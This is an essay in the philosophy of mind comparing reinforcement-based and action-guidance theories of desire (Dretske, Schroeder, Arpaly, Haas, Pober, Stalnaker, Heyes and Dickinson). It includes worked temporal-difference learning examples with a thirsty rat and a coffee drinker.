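# Is Desire a Source of Reinforcement or a Guide to Action? Theories of Desire and Reward-Based Models of Agency

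## What a desire is and how learning from reward works

Desire is the state of mind people report with words such as "want", "wish" and "crave". Philosophers use it, together with belief, to explain why people act. Psychologists and neuroscientists study the learning and brain activity that accompany it, and computer scientists build agents whose behaviour people are inclined to describe in the same words. Two accounts of what desire is are closely relevant to this scientific work. On a reinforcement-based account, a state is a desire because it helps produce the reward signals that drive learning. On a control-based account, a state is a desire because it guides the choice and pursuit of actions toward an outcome. Comparing them requires terms from the philosophy of mind and from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn what to do from the results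 of their actions.

### What wanting something usually does

A woman who wants a cup of coffee will, other things being equal, get up and make one. If she can't do so right away, she feels an urge to. She enjoys the thought of coffee and is bothered by not having it. Her mind keeps going back to it, and she notices the café sign across the road. When she gets a good cup, she learns from the success and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) lists similar effects for a character called Nora, who desires tea. Few philosophers doubt that desires ordinarily have such effects.

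They disagree about which of the effects makes her state a desire and which merely tend to accompany it. An illness may usually cause a fever, but a doctor can still ask whether a patient without a fever has the illness. Similarly, we can ask whether a creature that never acted, never felt pleasure, or never learned could want coffee.

Most philosophers who have a theory of desire define it by its role in action. On their view, to want coffee is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to get one coffee. Timothy Schroeder instead identifies desires with states that drive reward-based learning. Others define desire by pleasure, so that to want coffee is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems that one has coffee and displeasure when it seems that one does not. Galen Strawson supports this view with imaginary creatures that can feel but cannot act, and that still seem to want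 the things that would please them. But pleasure seems to be caused by getting what one wants, and a cause is distinct from its effect.

Other theories define desire in terms of goodness, so that wanting coffee means believing that coffee is good, or having it appear good to you. Rats are a problem for this view, because a rat seems to want to get away from a cat but seems to have no concept of goodness. T. M. Scanlon explains desire in terms of attention. A person who desires something keeps thinking of it in a favourable light, and her attention goes to considerations that count in its favour. But a fan who wants her team to win also attends to any news of the match, including news that gives her no reason to want a win. Holistic theorists count a state as a desire if it has enough of the usual features, rather than choosing one, and leave "enough" somewhat vague.

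In their introduction to the philosophical literature on desire, Lauria and Deonna complain that it has settled into dogmas, mainly that desires are motivational states. Another dogma they list is that the brain's reward system is the key to understanding desire. So neither the control-based nor the reinforcement-based account is a neutral starting point.

### Kinds of desire, and direction of fit

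An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, while an instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means to something else. A woman may want to drink coffee for its own sake and want to grind the beans only because grinding them leads to drinking coffee. A person can also want the same thing in both ways, as when a father wants his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would sleep badly otherwise. Some desires derive from other desires without being instrumental. Someone who wants to be civil may therefore want to hold her tongue with a noisy neighbour, but holding her tongue is an instance of civility rather than a means to it.

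Desires also differ in whether they are active at a given moment. A person can have a standing desire for new skates for three months, even while she sleeps. The desire is occurrent when it makes her stop at a shop window. Some philosophers count only occurrent desires as real and treat standing desires as dispositions to produce them. But standing desires seem to help explain what people notice. If Nora notices a new tin on her boyfriend's kitchen counter, the natural explanation is that she already wanted to know what tea was available.

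Desires also vary in strength, which is usually tested by choice. All else being equal, the stronger of two desires is the one a person would act on if she thought she could satisfy either but not both. The test is imperfect, since a parent may do less for a child when sleepy than when wide awake without caring any less about the child's welfare.

A desire is usually satisfied by a state of affairs, even where ordinary speech mentions only an object. A woman who "wants coffee" wants to drink some soon, so owning an unopened bag of beans or drinking a cup next year would not satisfy her desire. The standard way to contrast desire with belief is by direction of fit. A belief should match the world, whereas the world satisfies a desire by coming to match it. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, recall Elizabeth Anscombe's illustration of this idea.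 A man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both pieces of paper have "butter" on them but the man has bought margarine. The detective can correct his mistake by crossing out a word, but the shopper's list contains no mistake, and crossing out a word on it would not put butter in the basket.

Philosophers disagree about what the direction-of-fit metaphor literally means. Some read it as a claim about norms, on which beliefs ought to conform to the world and the world ought to conform to desires. Others read it causally, so that the world tends to produce true beliefs and desires tend to produce the conditions that satisfy them. The causal reading comes close to building action into the definition of desire, which would assume the action-based theory rather than argue for it. It also fits poorly with desires that no action could satisfy,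 such as the wish never to have been born. Both action-based and reward-based theories can accept the more modest claim that desires have satisfaction conditions and are not mistaken when the world fails to match them.

### The parts of a reinforcement learning model

A reinforcement learning model has an agent and an environment. At each moment the agent is in some *state*, such as a light being on or the coffee jar being empty. It takes an *action*, and a new state follows. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, and it may specify one action or assign probabilities to several. The *reward function* assigns an immediate number to each outcome. The *reward signal* is the number that the learner receives at a given moment or, in an animal, the brain event that plays the same role. In this technical sense, juice is a cause of reward, not the reward itself.

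An engineer writes the reward function for an artificial agent, but it is hard to say where an animal's rewards come from. In *Reinforcement learning*, the philosopher Haas assumes only that minds assign rewards to sensory input through processes below the level of the person, and leaves open how they do so.

The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, so it has to consider later rewards as well as immediate ones. The *value* of a state or an action is the total future reward the agent can expect from it, given the policy it follows. Most models count distant rewards for less, using a discount factor *g* between 0 and 1. With *g* = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it arrives one step later and 0.81 if two steps later.

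Coffee illustrates the difference between reward and value. Drinking it may be rewarding, as Haas points out, while grinding the beans almost certainly is not. Grinding still has value because, under the right policy, it leads to drinking. This difference parallels the one between intrinsic and instrumental desire, and researchers on artificial agents rely on a similar contrast. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), for instance, studies what happens when an AI agent conflates a person's instrumental goals with her terminal goals, which she has for their own sake.

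Many researchers assume that any goal can be written as the maximisation of expected cumulative reward. This assumption, which they call the reward hypothesis, needs qualifying. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), a standard reward function can represent an agent's preferences among policies if and only if those preferences obey five axioms. Four are the axioms of expected-utility theory, and the fifth is a condition on how the agent treats time.

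### The learning rule, worked through

An agent rarely knows the value of a state in advance and has to estimate it. One simple rule for doing so is:

V(s) becomes V(s) + *a*[*r* + *g*V(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the current estimate for the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has moved into, and *r* is the reward it received on the way. The part in square brackets is the *reward prediction error*, which is what the agent has just received plus what it now expects, minus what it expected a moment ago. The learning rate *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error goes into the new estimate.

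The rule belongs to a class of procedures that Sutton introduced in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988). Temporal-difference methods compare a prediction with the next prediction, whereas earlier methods compared it with the eventual outcome. In an example Haas borrows from Sutton's paper, a forecaster says on Monday that the chance of rain on Saturday is 90%, and on Tuesday she says it is 60%. She can tell on Tuesday, without waiting for Saturday, that Monday's figure was probably too high. With a learning rate of 0.5, she would revise that figure to 75%.

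Suppose that a light comes on, and a moment later a thirsty rat receives juice with a reward of 1. Let *a* = 0.5 and *g* = 1, so that there is no discounting, and let the light start with a value of 0. Nothing follows the juice, so the value of the next state is also 0. At the first pairing the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the light rises by half of that, to 0.5. At the second pairing the rat gets the same juice but already expects a reward of 0.5, so the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the value rises to 0.75. At the third the error is 0.25 and the value rises to 0.875.

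An error also occurs when the light comes on. If nothing warns the rat that the light is coming, the wait beforehand has a value of about 0, so the light's arrival produces a positive error. The more strongly the light already predicts juice, the larger this error is.

| Pairing | Error when the light comes on | Error at the juice | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
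| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

As learning goes on, the error moves from the juice to the light. Neuroscientists have found a similar pattern in the firing of dopamine neurons. By the tenth pairing, the error at the juice is about 0.002, so the juice changes the estimates very little, even though it still delivers a reward of 1. Reward is therefore different from reward prediction error, which is what changes the estimates. Anyone who defines desire through learning has to say which of the two matters, because a person can keep wanting a morning coffee that stopped surprising her long ago.

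Value can also spread to earlier events. If a tone precedes the light once the light's value is close to 1, the rule raises the tone's value from 0 to about 0.5 on the first occasion. No reward arrives between the tone and the light, but the tone gains value because the light already has it. With repetition, the tone's value approaches 1 if there is no discounting, or 0.9 if *g* = 0.9. In this way an agent can come to value a long chain of events even though only the last is rewarding.

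The example is idealised. Simple models of this kind use a few numbers, updated in small steps, both to summarise past rewards and to drive future choices. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026) questions whether this is true of humans, whose choices may draw on memory in richer ways.

### Stored values and planning

So far the rat has only had to predict. Suppose it now has a lever that delivers the juice while the light is on. The same kind of rule can estimate the value of an action, and the estimate for pressing has reached 0.875. The rat could instead groom, which has a steady value of 0.3. An experimenter then makes the juice worthless while the rat is away from the lever, for instance by following the juice with illness, so the reward from the juice drops from 1 to 0.

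*Model-free learning* stores values or action tendencies acquired by trial and error, without using a model of consequences. A purely model-free rat that always takes the option with the higher stored value presses the lever, because pressing has a value of 0.875 and grooming has a value of 0.3. Nothing that happened away from the lever has changed the value of pressing. When the rat presses and tries the juice again, it registers an error of 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, and the value of pressing falls to 0.4375. That is still more than 0.3, so it presses again. After the second disappointing taste, the value is about 0.22 and the rat turns to grooming. The values would have been the same if the juice had failed to arrive, because the reward entered into the rule would also have been 0.

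In *model-based control*, an agent predicts the likely outcomes of an action and evaluates how good those outcomes now are. A rat using this kind of control knows that pressing produces juice and that juice is currently worth 0, so it assigns pressing a value of 0 and grooms at the first opportunity. Psychologists use this manipulation, called outcome devaluation, to find out which kind of control produces an animal's behaviour.

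Planning is slower than looking up a stored number, because the possibilities multiply with each step. A chess player who looks three moves ahead has to search a rapidly branching tree. A planner also makes mistakes when its information is wrong. If the experimenter has secretly disconnected the lever, the planner will still press it for juice it likes, and if its record of the juice's worth is out of date, it will make the same mistake as the model-free learner. A single agent can use both model-free learning and model-based control. Haas associates the first with habit and the second with goal-directed decisions, and describes both as at work in people and other animals.

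### Where a desire might be found in the model

de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, asks what, if anything, the reward function corresponds to in us. He notes that reward does two jobs in the standard model. It supplies the signals that update the learner, and it is the quantity the learner tries to maximise. A reinforcement-based account of desire starts from the updating. The idea of something an agent tries to achieve sounds more like control. Since one number does both jobs, the formalism alone does not settle which of them is the mark of a desire.

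A desire might be whatever determines the reward, which here is the fact about the woman that makes drinking coffee, and not drinking dishwater, produce a positive signal. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, describes the reward function as capturing the agent's "aims", the things it seeks for their own sake. Schroeder's theory is of this kind and covers only intrinsic desires. The reward signal itself would be a poor candidate because it occurs when the coffee arrives, and people mostly want coffee before they have it. Whatever determines the reward persists even during sleep, as a standing desire should.

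Another candidate for desire is the value estimate, which predicts reward. Haas proposes that to desire something is to attribute subjective reward or expected value to it, again below the level of the person. This allows for instrumental desires, such as the desire to grind the beans. Direction of fit causes some difficulty here. When a value estimate doesn't match what happens, the learning rule corrects the estimate, much as the detective corrects his record. In that respect, the estimate behaves like a belief about future reward. But it also steers choice directly, which beliefs are usually thought not to do without a desire.

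Control-based accounts look for desire in the remaining candidate, which is whatever selects the action. A policy alone is not enough, because it can be a bare table that maps "light on" to "press" without mentioning juice, which makes it hard to say what outcome the agent is pursuing. A planner does represent the outcome, and its current estimate of the reward guides the choice directly, whereas in a model-free learner reward influences choice only through the history of learning.

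What the rat wants once the juice is worthless depends on which candidate is desire. When the model-free rat reaches for the lever, its reward function assigns juice 0, but its stored value for pressing is still 0.875 and its policy selects the press. If desire is what fixes the reward, the rat does not want the juice. It does want something if desire is what predicts reward or selects action, though that may be only to press the lever.

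## Theories that define desire by the reward signals it produces

Schroeder's theory that a desire is whatever makes an outcome rewarding develops an idea of Fred Dretske's. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske asked what beliefs and desires could still explain once physiologists had explained how nerves and muscles move an arm. He answered that reasons explain how an animal came to be wired as it is, and that much of this wiring comes from learning.

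### Dretske on desire and reinforcement

Dretske distinguishes *triggering causes* from *structuring causes*. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the difference with a thermostat that turns on a heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The triggering cause is the fall in temperature. The structuring cause is the work of the person who connected the thermostat to the heater rather than to the washing machine, which explains why a fall in temperature turns on the heater at all. On Dretske's view, a person's reasons are structuring causes. They explain why an internal state produces one movement rather than another.

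In the thirsty rat example, some state of the rat's brain occurs only when the light is on, and so indicates the light. At first this state has no effect on the rat's paws. But pressing the lever while the light is on brings juice, and in time the state comes to cause pressing. It causes pressing because it indicates the light, so Dretske counts it as a belief that the light is on. The rat's desire for juice is the tendency that allowed this link between the state and pressing to form. More generally, a "pure desire" for R is a tendency for an indicator to become linked to a movement when that movement yields R.

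For Dretske, the desire lets juice change the rat's behavior but does not itself move the paw. He was still trying to explain action, though, and philosophers classify him in different ways. Lauria and Deonna, in *The Nature of Desire* (2017), list him among those who think desire is essentially motivational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his book is the source of Schroeder's learning-based theory, although he did not offer a complete theory of desire himself.

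Ludwig aims his objections at Dretske's account of belief but thinks similar ones apply to desire. If you became convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, you would still explain what he did by citing what he wanted. If reasons were structuring causes, your explanation would be about a learning history he does not have. Ludwig also objects that behaviour is too flexible for the account. A man who believes you have insulted him may return the insult, hit you, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. A link from one internal state to one movement cannot explain this range of responses. Dretske could say that learning gives the state a more flexible role, but Ludwig replies that simple reinforcement would then no longer explain how the state acquired that role.

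These objections cast more doubt on the explanatory role Dretske gives desire than on the existence of a tendency to be reinforced. A man who came into existence five minutes ago could have a brain that would make juice reinforcing, even though juice had not yet shaped anything he did.

### Desire as what makes something a reward

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Schroeder argues that desire consists entirely in something close to this tendency. The three faces are motivation, pleasure and reward, and he holds that only reward is essential. In his formula, quoted by Haas, to have an intrinsic desire that P is to use one's capacity to represent P, in perception or thought, "to constitute P as a reward". To be averse to P is to use that capacity to constitute P as a punishment. Schroeder restated the theory with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*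 (Pober 2024) gives their shorter formula, on which to desire P intrinsically is to constitute P as a reward.

According to this theory, something such as juice is a reward only for an animal whose brain responds to it with a certain kind of signal, and the signal is a reward signal because it drives a certain kind of learning. Arpaly and Schroeder mean the kind of learning we describe when we say that a boy "learned to speak more in class", as opposed to learning a date in history. Unlike reinforcement learning researchers, they call the juice itself the reward.

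Their example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer. Juan's partner moves toward him, he takes a matching step back, and the partner smiles as the dance continues smoothly. If his brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, the smile is a reward and Juan becomes more likely to make that step again. It follows that he wanted the smile, though probably only as an instance of something he wants intrinsically, such as his partner's approval. He need not have thought about any of this while dancing.

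Juan's desire for approval is a standing one, so Arpaly and Schroeder do not identify it with the momentary signal. For Schroeder, to desire something is to be "so organized" that representations of it, if they occur, will contribute to producing reward signals. Pober compares this organisation to a light bulb. The desire is the bulb, seeing the smile flips the switch, and the learning signal is the light. Juan still has the desire when there is no signal, just as the bulb is still there when the light is off.

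The word "contribute" lets the definition cover rewards that are no longer surprising, like the rat's juice after many pairings. If the juice had not arrived, the error would have been about −1. The juice therefore still adds 1 to the calculation, as it did on the first day, but expectation cancels nearly all of it. Similarly, a woman can want her usual morning coffee because it contributes to the signal, even when the total barely changes.

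The theory also explains why desires usually lead to action, without defining desire in terms of action. On Schroeder's model, representations in the cortex and hypothalamus send signals to dopamine cells in the midbrain. Those cells send out a reward signal that drives learning and acts on the striatum, a region that helps to select movements. A strong desire produces a strong signal and so, other things being equal, a strong tendency to act. If a desire's strength is its contribution to learning, the sleepy parent's desire can stay just as strong while its effect on behaviour weakens. Neuroscientists dispute whether these brain structures compute reward, but the philosophical theory could still hold if some other structure did.

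### Treating desire as a natural kind

No one acquires the idea of desire by being taught about reinforcement. The theory also implies that a creature unable by nature to move or feel could want sunny days, if it could represent them and learn in the right way. Many people will find this outlandish. Schroeder's defence depends on a view about how words like "desire" get their meaning.

Arpaly and Schroeder compare desire to water. People identified water by familiar features, such as being the clear, drinkable liquid found in rivers and rain, long before chemists discovered that it was H2O. Those features fixed what the word referred to but did not define it, since ice is water although no one can drink it. In the same way, Arpaly and Schroeder say, "states of the reward system are the unfamiliar essence of desire". A person can know that she wants coffee without knowing this. Behme's 2005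 review of *Three Faces of Desire* makes a similar point about Schroeder's theory of pleasure: someone aware of water around her is aware of H2O, though she may not know it under that description.

To apply the method to desire, Arpaly and Schroeder begin with the actions, feelings and thoughts that people associate with wanting things, then look for something in the brain that causes them all. If scientists find that this cause forms a useful kind for explaining, predicting and controlling what people do, then "desire" has referred to it all along. Its familiar effects would not define it, just as being drinkable does not define water. Arpaly and Schroeder therefore describe intrinsic desires as brain states that commonly, but not necessarily, cause impulses to act.

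Carolyn Morillo also thinks that the reward system is the common cause of what we associate with desire, but she holds that its release of dopamine is pleasure, and so that desires are episodes of pleasure. Schroeder, by contrast, thinks that pleasure is one of the system's effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research in which rats deprived of their reward systems could still enjoy tastes, which is hard to reconcile with Morillo's view that dopamine release is pleasure.

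In his chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection, Schroeder explains how facts about the brain can count against a philosophical theory. If philosophers say only that a mental state causes movement, they can attach its name to whatever turns out to cause movement. They risk being wrong once they attribute several effects to the state, because there may be no single brain event that has them all. Schroeder uses this test, which his own theory must also pass, against Scanlon's claim that judgements about reasons cause all intentional actions, tracing the causes of movement back from the spinal cord and the motor cortex.

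Identifying desires with states of the dopamine system would fail if the familiar effects of desire had more than one kind of cause. The word "jade", for example, turned out to cover two minerals, and on Pober's version of the method, scientists should drop a term that was meant to name one kind but names two. The review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the possibility that all desires need the dopamine system to produce action without all being states of that system. Some might instead come from judgements about what would be best, whether or not it would be rewarding. This is a serious difficulty for Arpaly and Schroeder, because damage to a pathway that all desires share would stop people from acting wherever the desires themselves were located. They need evidence about where motivation starts as well as what it passes through.

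Hartner (2014), in *From desire to subjective value*, questions more generally whether neuroscientists will find anything that fits the word "desire". Chemists found something that fitted "water", but that does not guarantee a similar result for desire. Neuroscientists who study choice have been developing an account based on "subjective value", roughly how much an option is worth to the person choosing. Hartner thinks this account does not mention beliefs or desires and probably cannot be restated in terms of them.

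### Two senses of "reward"

The review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accuses Schroeder of conflating two senses of "reward". In the ordinary sense, a reward is something a person deserves or has knowingly worked for. For example, a girl gets an ice cream for tidying her room, and she tidies it again the next week because she expects another. In experimental psychology, a reward is anything that reinforces behaviour, and reinforcement needs no foresight or awareness.

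According to the reviewer, Schroeder needs the psychologist's sense of "reward" to match the ordinary one. He argues roughly that learning theory reveals what reward is, and that being rewarded consists in being given something one desires, so learning theory will also reveal what desire is. But the first premise is about reward in the psychologist's sense and the second is about reward in the ordinary sense, so the conclusion does not follow if the senses differ.

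Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that they no longer need this argument. In their joint book they define a reward by the learning it triggers. As Pober explains, a reward in this technical sense is related to the ordinary kind, but it takes no effort to obtain and the person who receives it always notices. Their main argument is then that the reward system "causes what desires cause", which does not depend on the ordinary meaning of "reward". This is a good reply, but it makes the theory depend much more on the causal evidence, because the truism that people find it rewarding to get what they want no longer supports it.

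The reviewer also objects to the theory's focus on standing desires. Appetite for food comes and goes, so Schroeder treats desires for food as merely instrumental to standing, unconscious desires to keep blood sugar, salt and so on near set levels. The reviewer replies that a hungry child reaching for a roll surely wants to eat it for its own sake. This is awkward for Schroeder because he and Arpaly explain instrumental desires as products of intrinsic desires and beliefs, and the child has no beliefs about blood sugar. A defender could instead allow the organisation that makes bread rewarding to change with hunger. The child would then want bread intrinsically before lunch and much less afterwards. This fits the formula well enough, but it makes some intrinsic desires less stable than Schroeder had in mind.

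### Haas's valuational theory

Schroeder's theory of intrinsic desire explains what it is to want one's father to be happy, but not what it is to want to take the bus today for the sake of the environment. Arpaly and Schroeder do not consider this a serious gap, because they think an intrinsic desire and some beliefs are enough to explain wanting to take the bus. Haas wants a single account of both, so the "valuational theory" defines desire as attributing reward or expected value to something.

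The account uses more of the reinforcement learning model than Schroeder's does, but value and instrumental desire do not match exactly. The light that precedes the rat's juice has value even before the rat has a lever, when the light only signals that juice is coming. It would be odd to say that the rat wants the light as a means to juice. Pober similarly warns against treating learned cues as instrumental desires, and says they are more like indicators of standing desires. Haas could restrict the theory to the values of actions, or to states that an agent can bring about, but then the agent's control over outcomes would be part of what makes something a desire.

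The "or" in the definition raises a related question. If reward and expected value are different quantities, desire might seem to be two kinds of thing, as jade is two minerals. Haas can answer that they work together in a single system for evaluating options. In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas (2023) argues that minds assess states of affairs as better or worse as well as representing them, and that the function of this valuation is to guide selection. This gives the two quantities a common function, though one closer to what a control-based theorist looks for than to reinforcement. Haas also suggests that philosophers might eventually replace the ordinary notion of desire with the technical notions of reward and expected value.

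### Pober's revision and the timing argument

Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder have picked the wrong ones. As he describes it, the system continuously computes two "streams", one for the reward the animal is receiving and one for the reward it can expect in the near future. Arpaly and Schroeder place desires in the received-reward stream, whereas Pober places them in the expected-reward stream. On his Revised Reward Theory, to desire P is to expect, through that stream, that P will be rewarding. The standing desire for P is the organisation that makes the system respond to cues that predict P, so a rat desires juice if its reward system responds to signs of juice.

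This kind of expectation is not a belief. Someone may be convinced that a childhood sweet will taste awful now, and still salivate when he sees the wrapper. Pober's own imagined diners, Homer and Marge, illustrate the difference between predicting reward and receiving it, but he says that his theory does not depend on intuitions about them. He rests it on an argument about timing:

1. Desires are states of the reward system.
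2. The most typical effect of a desire is that the animal tries to get something, which it must do before it has the thing.
3. The received-reward stream responds to juice only when the rat gets the juice, whereas the expected-reward stream responds as soon as a cue for juice appears.
4. So the rat's occurrent desire for juice is activity in the expected-reward stream.
5. An occurrent desire is the activation of a standing desire, as light is the activity of a bulb.
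6. So the standing desire for juice is a state of the expected-reward stream too.

The argument is persuasive about occurrent desires, because a signal that arrives with the juice cannot be what made the rat reach for the lever. But Arpaly and Schroeder's theory is about standing desires. The organisation that makes juice rewarding existed before the light came on, and it had already affected the rat's behaviour by producing reward signals on earlier occasions, which raised the value of pressing. In Dretske's terms it is a structuring cause, just as someone's earlier wiring of a thermostat helps explain why the heater is on today. Arpaly and Schroeder could therefore deny that an occurrent desire is the activation of a standing one, and say instead that standing desires produce occurrent ones through learning.

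This reply explains present action by past learning, so it has trouble with Ludwig's five-minute-old man, who has desires that move him but no past. It also has trouble with the model-free rat that keeps pressing the lever after the juice has become worthless. Arpaly and Schroeder would have to say that something other than an intrinsic desire for juice moves the rat, much as they say that inflated expectations of reward, and not desire alone, move an addict. Pober can say that the rat still wants the juice until it finds out that the juice is now worthless.

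They could also question whether the organisation that makes juice rewarding is active only when the agent receives the juice. A planner might evaluate the juice in advance by representing it and drawing on that same organisation. Pober would probably count the result as an expected reward. In such an agent, the two theories could pick out much the same standing state.

The remaining dispute is over whether occurrent desires explain standing desires or the reverse. Pober's conclusion follows if a state counts as a standing desire because of the occurrent desires it produces when active. The reviewer of *Three Faces of Desire* thinks that the pleasure-based theorists Schroeder criticises understood standing desires this way, and that Schroeder proceeds in the opposite direction. Timing alone cannot show which direction is right. But the natural-kind method gives Pober some support, since it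 involves looking for whatever causes the familiar effects of desire, and the chief effect on his list is action.

That choice brings his theory closer to a control-based account, because he now chooses one state of the reward system over another for its part in getting an animal to act. The definition still mentions reward and learning signals, and a bare disposition to act, such as that of Warren Quinn's man who turns on every radio he meets, is still not a desire.

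A less obvious part of Pober's theory also connects desire to planning. Pober requires a real connection in the brain between the cue and the thing desired, because otherwise a response to the light would have nothing to do with juice. The simple learning rule does not provide this connection, because it gives the light a value without recording that the reward will be juice rather than, say, food. A rat that desires juice in Pober's sense must therefore also learn what the light predicts. This knowledge is a small part of a model of the world, and planning means using such models to choose actions.

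### Whether a desire can be a prediction

Arpaly and Schroeder considered placing desires in the expected-reward stream but rejected the idea because predictions are true or false, and a desire, like the shopper's list, is neither. They think the received-reward stream avoids this problem because its activity partly constitutes the amount of reward the animal is getting. It does not represent that amount, so it cannot misrepresent it. Their objection to the expected-reward stream would apply equally to the expected values in Haas's theory.

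Pober replies with a distinction from Bence Nanay. The *intrinsic* direction of fit of a representation concerns how it relates to what it represents, while its *extrinsic* direction of fit concerns how someone uses it or what role it plays. Suppose that Pober both believes and desires that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. The two states have the same content, which tomorrow's weather will make true or false. If the morning is grey, he should give up the belief, but he should respond to the desire by using a weather-controlling machine if he has one, and by being sorry if he does not. The states differ in what he should do with them, not in what they represent. Schroeder himself holds that beliefs and desires get their contents from the same representational capacities. Pober therefore concludes that a desire can have the content of a prediction as long as we do not treat it like a predictive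 belief.

This shows that a state can be a desire even if its content can be true or false. But expected reward still poses a problem. In the Boston example, Pober desires that it be sunny. The expected-reward stream represents sun and also predicts how rewarding it will be. When that prediction is wrong, the learning rule corrects it, as we would correct a predictive belief. So by Pober's own test, which looks at how a state is used, expected reward fits the world as a belief does.

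It also steers the rat's choices, as a desire does. Pober could accept both descriptions and point out that people stop wanting things that disappoint them. He would then have to accept that a desire can be mistaken about how rewarding its object will be, which Arpaly and Schroeder deny. Philosophers call a state with both directions of fit a "besire". They have mostly discussed besires in connection with moral judgements that might motivate people on their own, but a thirsty rat's expectation of juice may be a simpler case.

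## Theories that define desire by its guidance of action

Pober moved desires to a different part of the reward system because a desire has to get an animal to act before the animal has what it wants. Control-based theorists go further and define desire by this effect. They often quote Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", although she was describing how we recognise wanting rather than defining it. A woman who craves coffee at midnight and has none in the house may not try to get any. Philosophers therefore define desire by a disposition to act, which she has because she would get some coffee if it were less trouble.

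### Dispositions to act

According to Robert Stalnaker, to desire P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if one's beliefs were true. He mentions beliefs because people sometimes act on false ones. *Desire and What It's Rational to Do* (Shaw, 2021) describes Bernard Williams's example of someone who wants a beer and mistakes a glass of petrol for one. Drinking from the glass won't get her a beer, but it would if her belief about its contents were true, so her desire for beer explains why she drinks.

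Stalnaker gives a matching definition of belief, which Railton quotes in his chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection. To believe P is to be inclined to do what would satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. Since each state is defined in terms of the other, a single action never reveals a desire. A woman who walks into a café may want coffee and believe that the café sells it, or want to see a friend and believe that he is inside. To find out which, we would have to see what she does in other circumstances, such as when the friend leaves.

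This pairing explains why one desire can lead to many kinds of behaviour, which was a problem for Dretske. What Ludwig's insulted man does depends on which kind of revenge he thinks will work. The pairing also explains how new information can change what people do without changing what they want.

The reference to belief also excludes some behaviour that nobody wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if desiring something were just being disposed to bring it about, a woman who tends to stutter would want to stutter. Michael Smith's version requires that a person who desires P be disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to bring P about. But Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault. Her nerves may then dispose her to serve that way, though she does not want to double-fault. Ruth Millikan and David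 Papineau can exclude this case because they define desire by biological function. On their view, desires have the function of producing actions that satisfy them, and the player's belief does not have the function of making her double-fault.

Other critics think a judgement about what is good can move someone to act without any desire. A father might go to a parents' meeting only because he judges that he should. Action-based theorists can deny that such a judgement could move him by itself. They can also require more of a desire, such as a tendency to feel pleasure, but then guiding action is no longer enough to make a state a desire.

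None of these definitions specifies what in a person or animal produces the disposition. We can attribute a desire for juice to the thirsty rat without knowing whether it plans or relies on stored values, just as we can know that a glass is fragile without knowing anything about its molecules. Both kinds of rat press the lever as long as the juice is good and the lever works. This generality is an advantage if very different creatures can have desires. But the definitions are little help in finding which part of a learning system is the desire, because the disposition belongs to the whole rat.

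### Goal-directed control

Psychologists have a more specific version of the theory. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend a standard they had proposed five years earlier. They hold that we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action rests on a rational interaction between the two. To meet this standard, the action must depend both on the animal's knowledge that the action causes the outcome and on how much the animal now values that outcome. *Translational studies of goal-directed action* adds that an individual may have both the knowledge and the value but fail to combine them.

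A pigeon can fail the knowledge criterion while looking very much as if it is trying to get food. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual stimulus came before food and pecked at the stimulus whenever it appeared. The experimenters then withheld the food on any trial in which the bird pecked. At first it pecked on every trial, so the stimulus no longer predicted food and the pecking died away. As the bird pecked less, the stimulus was again followed by food, and the pecking resumed. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

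Allen and Bekoff suggested that an animal in this position might reasonably believe that its response sometimes works. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the pigeon starts pecking again because *not* pecking has brought it food. A bird that knew the effect of its pecks would have no reason to start again.

An action that meets both criteria requires a longer process. Suppose a woman at home thinks of having a coffee. She represents the outcome, drinking coffee, and predicts which actions might lead to it. She thinks there is a 50% chance of finding enough coffee in the kitchen and a 90% chance that the café is open. She also weighs what coffee is worth to her now against the trouble of getting it. Suppose looking in the kitchen is 1 unit of trouble and walking to the café is 3.

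| Worth of coffee to her now | Kitchen | Café | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no coffee yet today) | 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 | 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 | Walks to the café |
| 4 (after one cup) | 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 | 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6 | Looks in the kitchen |
| 0 (feeling ill) | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 3 = −3 | Stays where she is |

When the value of coffee changes, her choice changes at once, without any new experience of kitchens or cafés. She also monitors her action after selecting it, so if the café is shut, she looks for another. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, cite evidence that people do the same on a much smaller scale, correcting a reaching movement while making it if something disturbs it. She stops looking for coffee when she has some. Monitoring and stopping are part of goal-directed action according to *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed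 choice*, which requires an agent to use a representation of the outcome both to select its behaviour and to regulate it.

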